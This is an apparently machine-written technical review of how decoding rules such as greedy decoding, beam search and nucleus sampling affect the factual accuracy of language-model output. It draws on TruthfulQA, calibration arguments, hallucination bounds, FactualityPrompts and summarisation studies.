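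Yoshida had evidence against the sketch's assumption that a chatbot spreads its probability over all those sonnets. In July 2023, he asked GPT-4 twenty times for a sonnet about language processing, and 18 of the poems began with "Upon". When the probability is concentrated on so few openings, a real sonnet is more likely to be the mode.

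## When the most probable claim is the true one (from 2021)

Several of the exact modes that Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel printed were fluent but false. So whether a decoding rule should aim for the most probable output also depends on how often a model's most probable claim is true.

### Falsehoods learned by imitation

On the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a language model is likely to give a false claim the highest probability. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies, after distinguishing two causes of false answers. The first is that a model has not learned its training distribution well enough. GPT-3, for example, gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812, when it is 152,643. A better model should make fewer such errors. The second cause is that people write many false things, and a model that learns their writing better should give those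 falsehoods more probability. Lin and colleagues call a false answer with high probability under the training distribution an imitative falsehood.

They therefore expected larger models to do worse, and they generally did. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, so the form of the questions probably did not cause the drop in truthfulness. A human participant with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time.

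The main scores came from greedy decoding, but a second test, which involved no decoding, makes it unlikely that greedy decoding caused the falsehoods. Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each true and false reference answer and measured what share of the total went to the true ones. No model did significantly better than chance, and larger models again did worse.

TruthfulQA shows that the top-ranked claim can be false for a systematic reason, but its scores don't estimate how often this happens on ordinary questions, because the selection was adversarial. Lin and colleagues tried their first batch of questions on the largest GPT-3 model, drawing several random samples per question, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model.

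### The benchmark since 2021

The finding about size has not lasted. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom created the benchmark, report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often score highest. Scores seem to improve with size even among base models, although Evans and colleagues are unsure whether this also holds when a model has to write its own answer. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, a gap they attribute to the chat models' later training.

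Evans and colleagues wrote the post because the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a flaw. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. One trick is to avoid options that paraphrase each other, since several of the wrong options often mean the same thing. Evans and colleagues' new version has one true and one false answer of similar length and style. Nearly all models scored higher on it, so they had probably not been relying on the trick.

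The new version has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and whether it opens with a negation. It picks the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the pairs that contributed most to the pattern left 476 of 790. The classifier is right on only 52.2% of these, and the ranking of 14 open-weight models stayed much the same.

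Models may also have seen the questions in training, which is called contamination. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) lists TruthfulQA among the affected benchmarks. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested for contamination by hiding part of a benchmark item and checking how closely a model could reproduce it. On TruthfulQA, the test flagged Google's gemma-7b but not the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that paraphrases, translations and blog posts about the questions can carry the same information, so deleting exact copies from the training data is not enough.

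Contamination can distort comparisons between decoding rules as well as between models. If a model has memorised the approved answer to a question, that answer is likely to be the most probable one, so greedy decoding will look better than it would on an unseen question about a misconception.

### Why a calibrated model's best guess is its top answer

Suppose a model gives the possible answers to a question the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, with all wordings of each answer added together. Suppose also that these probabilities are calibrated, so that of all the answers given a probability of 0.7, 70% are right. Returning the top answer is then right with probability

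max pᵢ

Sampling returns answer i with probability pᵢ, and that answer is right with probability pᵢ, so sampling is right with probability

Σ pᵢ²

The second figure can never exceed the first. Replacing one factor in each pᵢ² by the largest probability can only increase the sum, and the probabilities add up to one:

Σ pᵢ² ≤ max pᵢ × Σ pᵢ = max pᵢ

A calibrated model's top answer and an answer sampled from it are equally likely to be right only if every answer with nonzero probability has the same probability. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the top answer is right 70% of the time and a sampled answer 58% of the time. Sharpening the distribution over answers with a temperature of 0.5 raises the sampled answer's accuracy to 64%.

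Mode-seeking can therefore reduce accuracy if the probabilities are not calibrated, or if the rule finds the most probable string rather than the most probable answer, which is what the argument is about. The argument also covers only accuracy, so its formulas leave out "I don't know", which is not a claim that can turn out right.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, an uncalibrated model ranks the true answer first on some, with probability 0.7. On the rest, it gives the true answer probability 0.3 and ranks it behind a false answer with probability 0.5.

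| Questions where the truth leads | Questions where a falsehood leads | Sampling accuracy | Top-answer accuracy | Average probability of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 54% | 60% | 62% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 30 | 70 | 42% | 30% | 56% |

In the first row, sampling gets 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 questions right on average, while always returning the most probable answer gets exactly the 60 where that answer is true. In the last row, sampling scores 12 points higher because it sometimes returns a true answer that isn't the most probable one.

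The model is miscalibrated in all three rows because it assigns probability 0.5 to claims that are never true. Poor calibration is therefore necessary but not sufficient for sampling to outperform mode-seeking decoding. Sampling can do better only if the answers the model ranks lower are right more often than the one it ranks first. In the last row, the top answers have an average probability of 56% but are right 30% of the time, so the model is severely overconfident.

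*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect a base model to be well calibrated. If the model's probabilities above some threshold are too high or too low overall, multiplying them all by some common factor and then rescaling the whole distribution would reduce the training loss. Training that has found a minimum should therefore have removed errors of this kind.

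But this is calibration to the training text, which is calibration about the world only if the text is accurate. Kalai and colleagues assume that it is, to simplify their analysis. If half of what people write about broken mirrors repeats the superstition, a model that gives the superstition a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated to the text but badly wrong about mirrors. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to expose such gaps, so they should resemble the last row of the table more than the first.

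A false answer may also be the most probable one for reasons other than repetition in the training text. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents false answers that Mistral, Gemma and Llama models give with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. It measures certainty partly by how far repeated samples agree in meaning. Sampling helps little in such cases, because most samples contain the same false answer. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 produced more of these confident errors.

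### Scattered and systematic errors

A model's most probable answer can be true even when the model gives most of its probability to false answers, as long as that probability is spread across different ones. If a true answer has probability t and k false answers share the rest equally, the true answer is the most probable when t > 1/(k + 1), by the same arithmetic as for faulty training examples. That threshold is half with one false answer and about 7.7% with twelve. Sampling returns the true answer with probability t however many false answers there are, so the advantage of mode-seeking over sampling depends heavily on how scattered the errors are.

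Krestnikov (2026) tested both kinds of error in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in another, a single false rule produced the error in every problem of a given type.

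The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for the problem, which is about twelve on average when the errors are random. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Share against random errors | Share against one consistent false rule |
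|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured the correct solution over random errors, and none favoured it over the consistent rule. The low figures for small models don't show a preference for falsehood. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1%, because much of its probability went to strings that weren't in that data. The figures slightly below 50% in the last column are mostly due to the false solutions being shorter.

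Earlier studies had usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. By that method the 86-million-parameter model looks much better, giving the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. Krestnikov thinks this overstates the model's preference for truth, because each wrong solution is improbable partly because it shares probability with the others. That objection is fair, but the sharing helps mode-seeking decoding. If a model had learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and had not memorised which error went with which problem, it would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of twelve errors about 4%. Its most probable solution would always be correct, even though half its samples would be wrong.

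Krestnikov's experiment with several false rules shows the same thing in trained models. With one false rule per problem type, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 47.0% of pairs. When a second rule was equally likely to supply the error, the figure rose to 79.1%. The second rule divided the probability of an error between two wrong solutions, while the correct solution's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

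One false rule lost to the correct version even though it was applied consistently. It corrupted only the first multiplication, and the correct version had 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov offers no explanation backed by measurements. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55% when the choice of error was unpredictable and about 43% when it followed a pattern that the model could learn. Even with a learnable pattern, the correct solution was more probable than the particular false one that the pattern selected, so a fall in the correct share does not necessarily mean that the mode became false.

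These are small models trained on artificial data, and results about rules of arithmetic may not carry over to popular misconceptions about history. The results do support the distinction between independent and repeated errors that the calibration argument needs. When errors are independent, the true answer remains the most probable under a wide range of conditions, but a single repeated error can displace it as soon as the two are about equally common.

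### When the truth has more wordings

A true answer's probability can also be split among several wordings, through the surface-form competition that Holtzman and colleagues described. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a total probability of 0.6, divided equally among six wordings, and a rival answer 0.4, divided into wordings of 0.25 and 0.15. Choosing the answer with the highest total probability is right 60% of the time, and sampling is right 52% of the time. Returning the single most probable string gives the rival answer, which is right only 40% of the time. Mode-seeking is therefore less accurate than sampling in this case, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

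*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* measures the competition by subtracting the probability of each listed wording from the total probability of all wordings of that answer, then summing the differences. If the list contains one wording of the first answer, with probability 0.1, and the rival's wording with probability 0.25, the sum is (0.60 − 0.10) + (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.65. This is the total probability that the listed strings leave out, but the ranking depends on how much more one answer loses than the other.

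Holtzman and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require listing every wording. They divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is":

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic phrase)

The correction gives a high score to a wording such as "U.S. of A." even when its probability after the question is modest, because the wording is rare in any context. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another set of science questions, so raw probability is sometimes the better guide.

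They consider the problem less serious when a model writes its own answer, because the output is likely to be valid as long as most of the probability is on valid strings. This is true of sampling, but a search for the most probable string can still return a bad string that outranks every good one, as it did with the empty translations. A misconception may have an extra advantage in such a search if people repeat it as a stock phrase, such as "seven years of bad luck", while the truth has no standard wording. None of the experiments above measured how often that happens.

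### Greedy decoding on questions about images

Fewer wordings compete when answers are short, so short answers are a better test of the calibration argument. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures and charts, usually with a number, a colour, a yes or no, or the letter of a listed option.

They prove that greedy decoding is at least as accurate as a given sampling rule if either of two conditions holds. The simpler condition is that the top answer's probability exceeds the sampled answer's, on average, by at least the sum of the two answers' calibration errors. Miscalibration is then too small to make sampling more accurate than greedy decoding.

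The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the table of 100 questions, the row with a 60/40 split does not meet it, but the top answer is still six points ahead. If the remaining 0.3 of probability on the first kind of question goes to one falsehood, and the remaining 0.2 on the second kind goes to another, the average lead is 0.12, while the calibration error of the top answer alone is 0.38.

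Chen and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks at three temperatures. In 24 of the 27 combinations, greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the standard deviation across random seeds. On ChartQA, which asks about charts, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.1% with greedy decoding, 81.1% with the best sampling method they tried, and 76.1% with plain sampling at temperature 1.

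Beam search scored only 81.4%, although it is designed to find more probable strings than greedy decoding does. Greedy decoding did better here for some reason other than the probability of the complete string.

Sampling beat greedy decoding in one case. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 35.7% with nucleus sampling and 34.8% with greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the poor calibration of LLaVA's top answers. This fits their theorem, but their calibration figures come from ChartQA, where greedy decoding was best for LLaVA too.

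They also examined 177 ChartQA questions that greedy decoding answered correctly and sampling did not. Many of the sampled answers were far off, such as 26000 for 2.6, or "Yes" to a question whose answer was 79. Only 2.5% were near-misses with a similar meaning. These look like the scattered errors that mode-seeking decoding removes. But the selection excludes every question that sampling answered correctly and greedy decoding did not, so it could not have revealed systematic errors in the most probable answers.

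For a model that writes out its reasoning, Chen and colleagues sample the reasoning and then decode the answer greedily. This improved results in 20 of 21 comparisons on Qwen3-VL-Thinking, by up to 2.9 points. The answer is the most probable one given the sampled reasoning, but it may not be the most probable across all possible lines of reasoning.

### Facts that appear once, and whether the bounds cover greedy decoding

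Even perfectly accurate training text doesn't prevent false output. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which one cannot work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They prove that, with high probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

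Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the facts in a large sample occur only once, about 20% of further observations will be facts not in the sample. A calibrated model must give roughly that much probability to claims absent from its training data. False claims vastly outnumber true ones in that group, and nothing in the data distinguishes them, so nearly all of that probability goes to false claims.

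The bound does not apply to facts that follow a rule, such as arithmetic, and does not explain errors about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that invents facts at about the rate in the bound, so the bound could not be much higher in general. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to question-answering models that can respond "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

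In both results, the error rate is the total probability that the model gives to false outputs, which is its error rate under plain sampling. Kalai and Vempala do not discuss greedy decoding, but their definitions apply to it if it is treated as a separate model that gives one output a probability of one. That model is badly miscalibrated. In the original setting, which has no questions, subtracting its miscalibration leaves a bound of roughly zero. Kalai and Vempala give a similar example, a model that always outputs "yay" and never states a falsehood. The same subtraction weakens the later bound, which covers questions, so the 20% figure does not apply to greedy answers.

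Greedy decoding still cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. If all 365 dates are equally probable for a birthday, the top date and a sampled date are each right one time in 365. This is the case where max pᵢ and Σ pᵢ² are equal. The only way to avoid a false answer is to give none, and the choice of decoding rule has a large effect on whether the model does that.

Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday as a day and month in digits, and each digit is a token. If "I don't know" has probability 0.40 and the 365 dates share the rest equally, sampling produces a made-up date 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always abstains, because the first token of "I don't know" has probability 0.40, while the most common first digit of a date, "1", has a probability of about 0.20.

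If the probability of "I don't know" is lowered to 0.15, sampling invents a date 85% of the time. The probability of the digit "1" rises to 0.28, so greedy decoding always begins a date and invents the rest. "I don't know" is still the string-level mode by a wide margin, because no single date has a probability above 0.0024. Greedy decoding lowers the fabrication rate from 60% to zero in the first case but raises it from 85% to 100% in the second, and neither theorem implies the direction of the change.

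### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers can make "I don't know" more or less probable through further training, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks wrongly encourage them to make it less probable. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave abstentions at most partial credit.

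Unlike the bounds, this argument also applies to greedy decoding, because it concerns which response earns the most points, not how a system produces it. For a calibrated model under this grading, the most probable answer has the highest expected score, even when its probability is low. A benchmark of this kind can therefore both favour mode-seeking and discourage abstention.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right has the expected score

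p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9 an error costs nine points, so an answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −2, and abstaining is better.

The best policy for a calibrated model is then to return the most probable answer if its probability exceeds t and to abstain otherwise. Greedy decoding and beam search instead return "I don't know" when that phrase, or its first token, outranks the alternatives, without comparing any answer's probability to t. The phrase's rank depends partly on how often people admit ignorance in similar text, which may have little to do with whether the most probable answer has a probability above t.

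## Greedy, beam and sampled text compared on factual accuracy (from 2022)

The calibration argument is about a single answer to a single question, but a model writing a paragraph has to supply many names, places and dates, any of which can be wrong. To compare decoding rules on such text, researchers need a way to check it against a reference.

### The FactualityPrompts test

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) introduced FactualityPrompts, a test made up of 8,000 true and 8,000 false sentences from FEVER, a collection of short claims that annotators wrote by rewording or altering Wikipedia sentences. One true sentence gives shortness of breath as a symptom of lung cancer, and a false one recommends drinking too much alcohol to prevent cancer. The model continues each sentence for up to 150 tokens. A filter then removes questions,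 first-person sentences and sentences without a name or date from the continuation, since these rarely contain a fact to check.

The test has two measures. The named-entity error is the share of names, places, dates and similar items in the continuation that do not appear on the relevant Wikipedia page. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that follow from the best-matching Wikipedia sentences, according to a separate model trained to recognise entailment. Text that those sentences neither support nor contradict lowers the ratio, so a ratio of 12% does not mean the other 88% is false.

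Three people checked 200 continuations against Wikipedia to test whether the measures track accuracy. The verdicts of one of them, a member of the research team, correlated at 0.81 with entailment and −0.77 with named-entity error. The majority verdict of all three correlated at only 0.47 and −0.46. The measures are therefore more reliable for comparing large sets of text than for judging a single passage.

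Lee and colleagues compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 on five base models that shared the same training data. These are the results for true opening sentences, with the share of continuations that end in a loop in the last two columns:

| Parameters | Named-entity error, nucleus | Named-entity error, greedy | Entailment, nucleus | Entailment, greedy | Loops, nucleus | Loops, greedy |
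|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 0.58% | 59.1% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 0.55% | 45.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% | 0.24% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 0.11% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 0.13% | 15.9% |

Greedy decoding was much more accurate than nucleus sampling on both measures at every model size. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding was more accurate than a model 64 times its size with nucleus sampling. After false opening sentences, the largest model's named-entity error was 28.0% with greedy decoding and 40.5% with nucleus sampling. Even after true opening sentences, its error with nucleus sampling was 33.3%.

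Larger models were more accurate under both decoding rules, unlike in the original TruthfulQA results. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to their test, which covers facts about particular things rather than misconceptions.

Some errors remained even with greedy decoding. The largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks. It also fabricated the claim that the actor Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister. Greedy decoding has no randomness, so reducing randomness further could not have corrected either error.

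### How far repetition flatters the greedy score

A text that repeats one safe sentence can score well on measures like these. One such measure is factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a reference supports. *Core* (2024) gives the extreme example of a biography of Joe Biden consisting only of "Biden is a human." repeated ten times, which gets a perfect score.

Some of the greedy continuations that Lee and colleagues print are accurate only because they repeat an accurate opening sentence. When the opening sentence said that San Francisco is the location of a bridge, greedy decoding produced "The bridge is located in San Francisco" again and again. Nucleus sampling produced "San Francisco is an island surrounded by bridges", which adds information but is false. When the opening sentence said that Cara Delevingne had a role in a film, greedy decoding copied it repeatedly.

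Loops can also repeat a falsehood. After a sentence claiming that Michael Jordan was inactive in the 1980s and 90s, greedy decoding made the same claim about his team, the Chicago Bulls.

The named-entity measure is harder to inflate than factual precision because it counts each distinct name only once, so repeating a correct name doesn't lower the error. Looping text still benefits, because it adds no new names that could count as errors. Sampled text also scores worse when it wanders off the subject, even if what it says is true. After a sentence about Jordan playing in the "Dream Team", one sample described Sophia Loren as an actress from Italy. This is correct, but her name is unlikely to be on the relevant Wikipedia page.

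Loops probably account for only a small part of greedy decoding's lead at 530 billion parameters. If they were the main reason for it, the lead should shrink as loops become rarer. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of greedy continuations ending in a loop fell from 59.1% to 15.9%, but the lead in named-entity error shrank only from 15.1 to 12.5 points, and the lead in entailment grew from 7.4 to 20.1 points.

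This count misses some uninformative text. One greedy continuation calls Andy Warhol a good artist, a good painter, a good drawer and a good illustrator in successive sentences, which does not count as a loop because the wording changes each time.

The diversity scores make greedy decoding look more repetitive than it is. Lee and colleagues measured the share of distinct four-token sequences across ten continuations of each prompt, and the largest model scored 0.90 with nucleus sampling and 0.08 with greedy decoding. But greedy decoding produces the same text all ten times, so it could not score much above 0.10 even if that text never repeated itself.

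Repetition is still a problem for near-greedy rules. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) compares sampling rules on long outputs. P-less, which usually leaves very few tokens to choose from, looped the most at temperatures up to 1.5.

### Why sampling invents names and dates

Most word choices in a sentence don't affect whether it is true, but a few do. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying Barack Obama was born in 1961, which becomes false if that one token is changed to 1962.

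These decisive choices are often the ones where the model is least certain. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares two points in a text where a model might spread its probability over many tokens. At the start of a new sentence, many continuations would be fine. At the name of a film's screenwriter, only a few names are right, and the spread reflects the model's lack of knowledge. The two distributions can look almost the same, so a nucleus cut-off that allows variety at the first point also allows invented names at the second.

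The calibration argument gives a rough estimate of how many errors random sampling should cause. Suppose the largest model's greedy error of 20.9% is its true error rate on names, the model is calibrated, and every name is equally hard. Its top candidate then has a probability of 0.791 each time, and plain sampling would get between 33% and 37% of names wrong, depending on how the remaining probability is divided. The measured error for nucleus sampling was 33.3%. The close match is partly luck, because names differ in difficulty and the nucleus cut-off removes some errors. But the estimate shows that random choice among uncertain names could produce a gap this large between greedy decoding and nucleus sampling.

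### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at its start. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" are not yet false, and it is the ending that makes them so. They therefore proposed factual-nucleus sampling, which shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence, the cut-off is

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

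The decay factor λ controls how fast the cut-off falls. With p and λ both at 0.9, the cut-off is 0.90 for the first token, 0.81 for the second, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. The cut-off returns to 0.9 after every full stop, because otherwise decoding would soon become greedy in a long text.

The floor ω stops the cut-off from falling too far within a sentence. With ω at 0.3, the cut-off reaches the floor at the twelfth token. From then on, the rule picks the most likely token if its probability is at least 0.3, as greedy decoding would, and otherwise samples from the most likely few. It can therefore still produce a made-up name late in a sentence when no token reaches 0.3.

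Adding these parts one at a time to the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave the following results for true opening sentences:

| Rule | Named-entity error | Entailment | Loops | Distinct four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| With decay, λ = 0.9 | 41.1% | 10.8% | 30.7% | 0.43 |
| With decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 0.52 |
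| With decay, reset and a floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| With decay, reset and a floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.78 |

Lowering the nucleus probability p as generation proceeds achieves most of greedy decoding's accuracy but also produces most of its repetitive loops. Resetting p at the start of each sentence removes two thirds of those loops with little loss of accuracy. Raising the lower bound on p to 0.7 nearly eliminates them but also halves entailment.

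A faster decay allows a more direct test of whether loops inflate greedy decoding's accuracy score. With λ at 0.5 and no floor, adding the reset cut the share of looping continuations from 33.1% to 17.8%. Accuracy barely changed, with named-entity error going from 39.9% to 39.3% and entailment from 13.0% to 12.8%. With the reset, the method was therefore as accurate as greedy decoding while producing about half as many loops.

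The assumption about sentence endings is a rule of thumb, and Chang and colleagues note that it might fail for some languages and for computer code. English sentences can also put the risky token early, as in "In 1912 the company opened", where the year comes while the nucleus is still wide. In their tests, factual-nucleus sampling beat ordinary nucleus sampling only at settings that produced less varied text.

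Further training can matter as much as the decoding rule. Lee and colleagues trained the same model on Wikipedia with the page title in front of every sentence, so that a sentence beginning "He previously served" also names the person. They also computed the training loss only on the second half of each sentence. With ordinary nucleus sampling, named-entity error then fell from 52.4% to 31.6%, below the original model's 39.9% with greedy decoding. Only 1.4% of continuations looped. But entailment was 7.6%, below greedy decoding's 12.9%. Training on Wikipedia without these two changes made almost no difference.

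### REAL sampling

Chang and colleagues compared models of different sizes to try to distinguish a lack of knowledge from legitimate variety in what could come next. Entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, usually falls as models grow. If it falls steeply for some token, a larger model would give the right answer, but if it stays level, there are probably many acceptable continuations.

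They fitted a curve to the entropies of seven Pythia models, a family of open models that share their training data, and extended it to a hypothetical model of infinite size. The difference between the actual model's entropy and this limit is the residual entropy R. REAL sampling then sets the nucleus cut-off to

p = exp(−R / T)

where T is a setting that trades accuracy against variety. Suppose the model's entropy is 3.0 both at the start of a sentence and at a screenwriter's name, but the estimated limits are 2.9 and 0.5. With T = 2, the cut-off is exp(−0.05), or 0.95, at the start of the sentence and exp(−1.25), or 0.29, at the name. In practice, a small model with 70 million parameters predicts the curve, which adds about 11% to the generation time.

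On FactualityPrompts with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, REAL sampling produced more factually accurate text than nucleus sampling at the same level of variety. A version that used only the model's entropy did worse, which supports the idea that uncertainty alone predicts errors poorly.

But a second technique, contrastive decoding, did beat greedy decoding on accuracy. It favours tokens to which a large model assigns much higher probability than a small one does, so it can change which token ranks first. A nucleus cut-off can only remove tokens from the bottom of the ranking, so tightening it brings the output closer to that of greedy decoding, including its errors.

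Chang and colleagues also prove that, with T = 1 and a perfect estimate of R, the cut-off excludes every false token. The proof assumes that the model's top tokens are factual and in the right proportions, so it doesn't cover cases like the Gayle Forman example, where the model ranks the false name first.

Human raters compared the combined method with nucleus sampling at p = 0.6 on 100 prompts. They rated it more factual in 35.5% of comparisons and less factual in 21.5%, with the rest tied. They rated REAL sampling alone more factual in 26% and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raters did not compare either method with greedy decoding, so the paper's claim to beat greedy decoding is based on the automatic measures.

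### Summaries and their sources

Researchers judge summaries on their faithfulness to the source. The model is given the source, so gaps in its knowledge of the world matter less, and it can copy from the text. Researchers often use two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DM. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, while the summaries in CNN/DM are longer and closer to the article's wording.

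*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared decoding methods using existing 406-million-parameter BART models, each fine-tuned for one dataset. On CNN/DM, an automatic checker called DAE found errors in 3.3% of summaries from beam search with ten beams, 8.2% from greedy decoding and 21.6% from nucleus sampling. On XSum, the rates were much higher and closer together, at 63.5%, 65.4% and 76.2% respectively.

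Human annotators rated 200 summaries from each collection for each decoding rule. The table gives the share in which they found no factual error. The last two rules are modified versions of beam search.

| Rule | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 32.0% | 81.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Beam of ten | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Beam of ten, re-ranked | 49.5% | 98.5% |
| Beam of ten with lookahead | 56.5% | 98.5% |

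Greedy decoding and beam search were both clearly more factually accurate than sampling. Beam search also did better than greedy decoding on CNN/DM, but on XSum it was behind by three summaries out of 200, which is too few to matter.

XSum's low scores are probably caused by its training data. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 70% of the dataset's human-written summaries contain details that the article does not support. A model that imitates these summaries well will also add unsupported details, and a decoding rule that relies only on the model's probabilities will not reliably leave them out.

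The re-ranked version takes the ten candidates from an ordinary beam search and returns the one that scores best on a combination of faithfulness measures. Its results show that the most probable candidate is often not the most faithful. As the beam widened, the best candidate became much more faithful, while the most probable one improved only slightly. The gains on automatic measures are partly circular, since the same measures are used to choose and evaluate the summary, but human ratings on XSum also rose, from 43.5% to 49.5%.

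Lookahead intervenes earlier, when the next token is chosen. For each of the five most probable tokens, it completes the summary greedily, scores the result for faithfulness and adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability. In one example, the model ranks "World" highest as the next word, but every summary that would follow is unfaithful, so lookahead selects "British" instead. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) continues this line of work by steering beam search with the model's internal signals of how well the facts support each continuation.

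Some of the gain comes from copying, since a summary that repeats the article's sentences is unlikely to contradict it. Wan and colleagues found that more faithful summaries copied more. But lookahead raised the share of error-free XSum summaries by 30% in relative terms, while a measure of original wording fell by only 7%, so copying probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

### The gap in newer models

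Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They used XSum and also TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with one-sentence summaries. Their main measure was AlignScore, which uses a trained model to estimate how well the source supports the summary, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

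| Collection | Model | Beam | Greedy | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BART (406 million) | 61.9 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| XSum | GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| XSum | LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
| XSum | DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 | 80.5 | 60.2 |
| TL;DR | BART | 84.9 | 80.6 | 42.5 |
| TL;DR | GPT-J | 89.6 | 83.6 | 60.3 |
| TL;DR | LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 83.7 |
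| TL;DR | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 89.1 | 87.9 | 75.6 |

The order is the same in every row, but the gap between beam search and sampling is much smaller for the newer models. On XSum it falls from 42.7 points with BART to 18.8 with LLaMA, and on TL;DR from 42.4 to 7.7.

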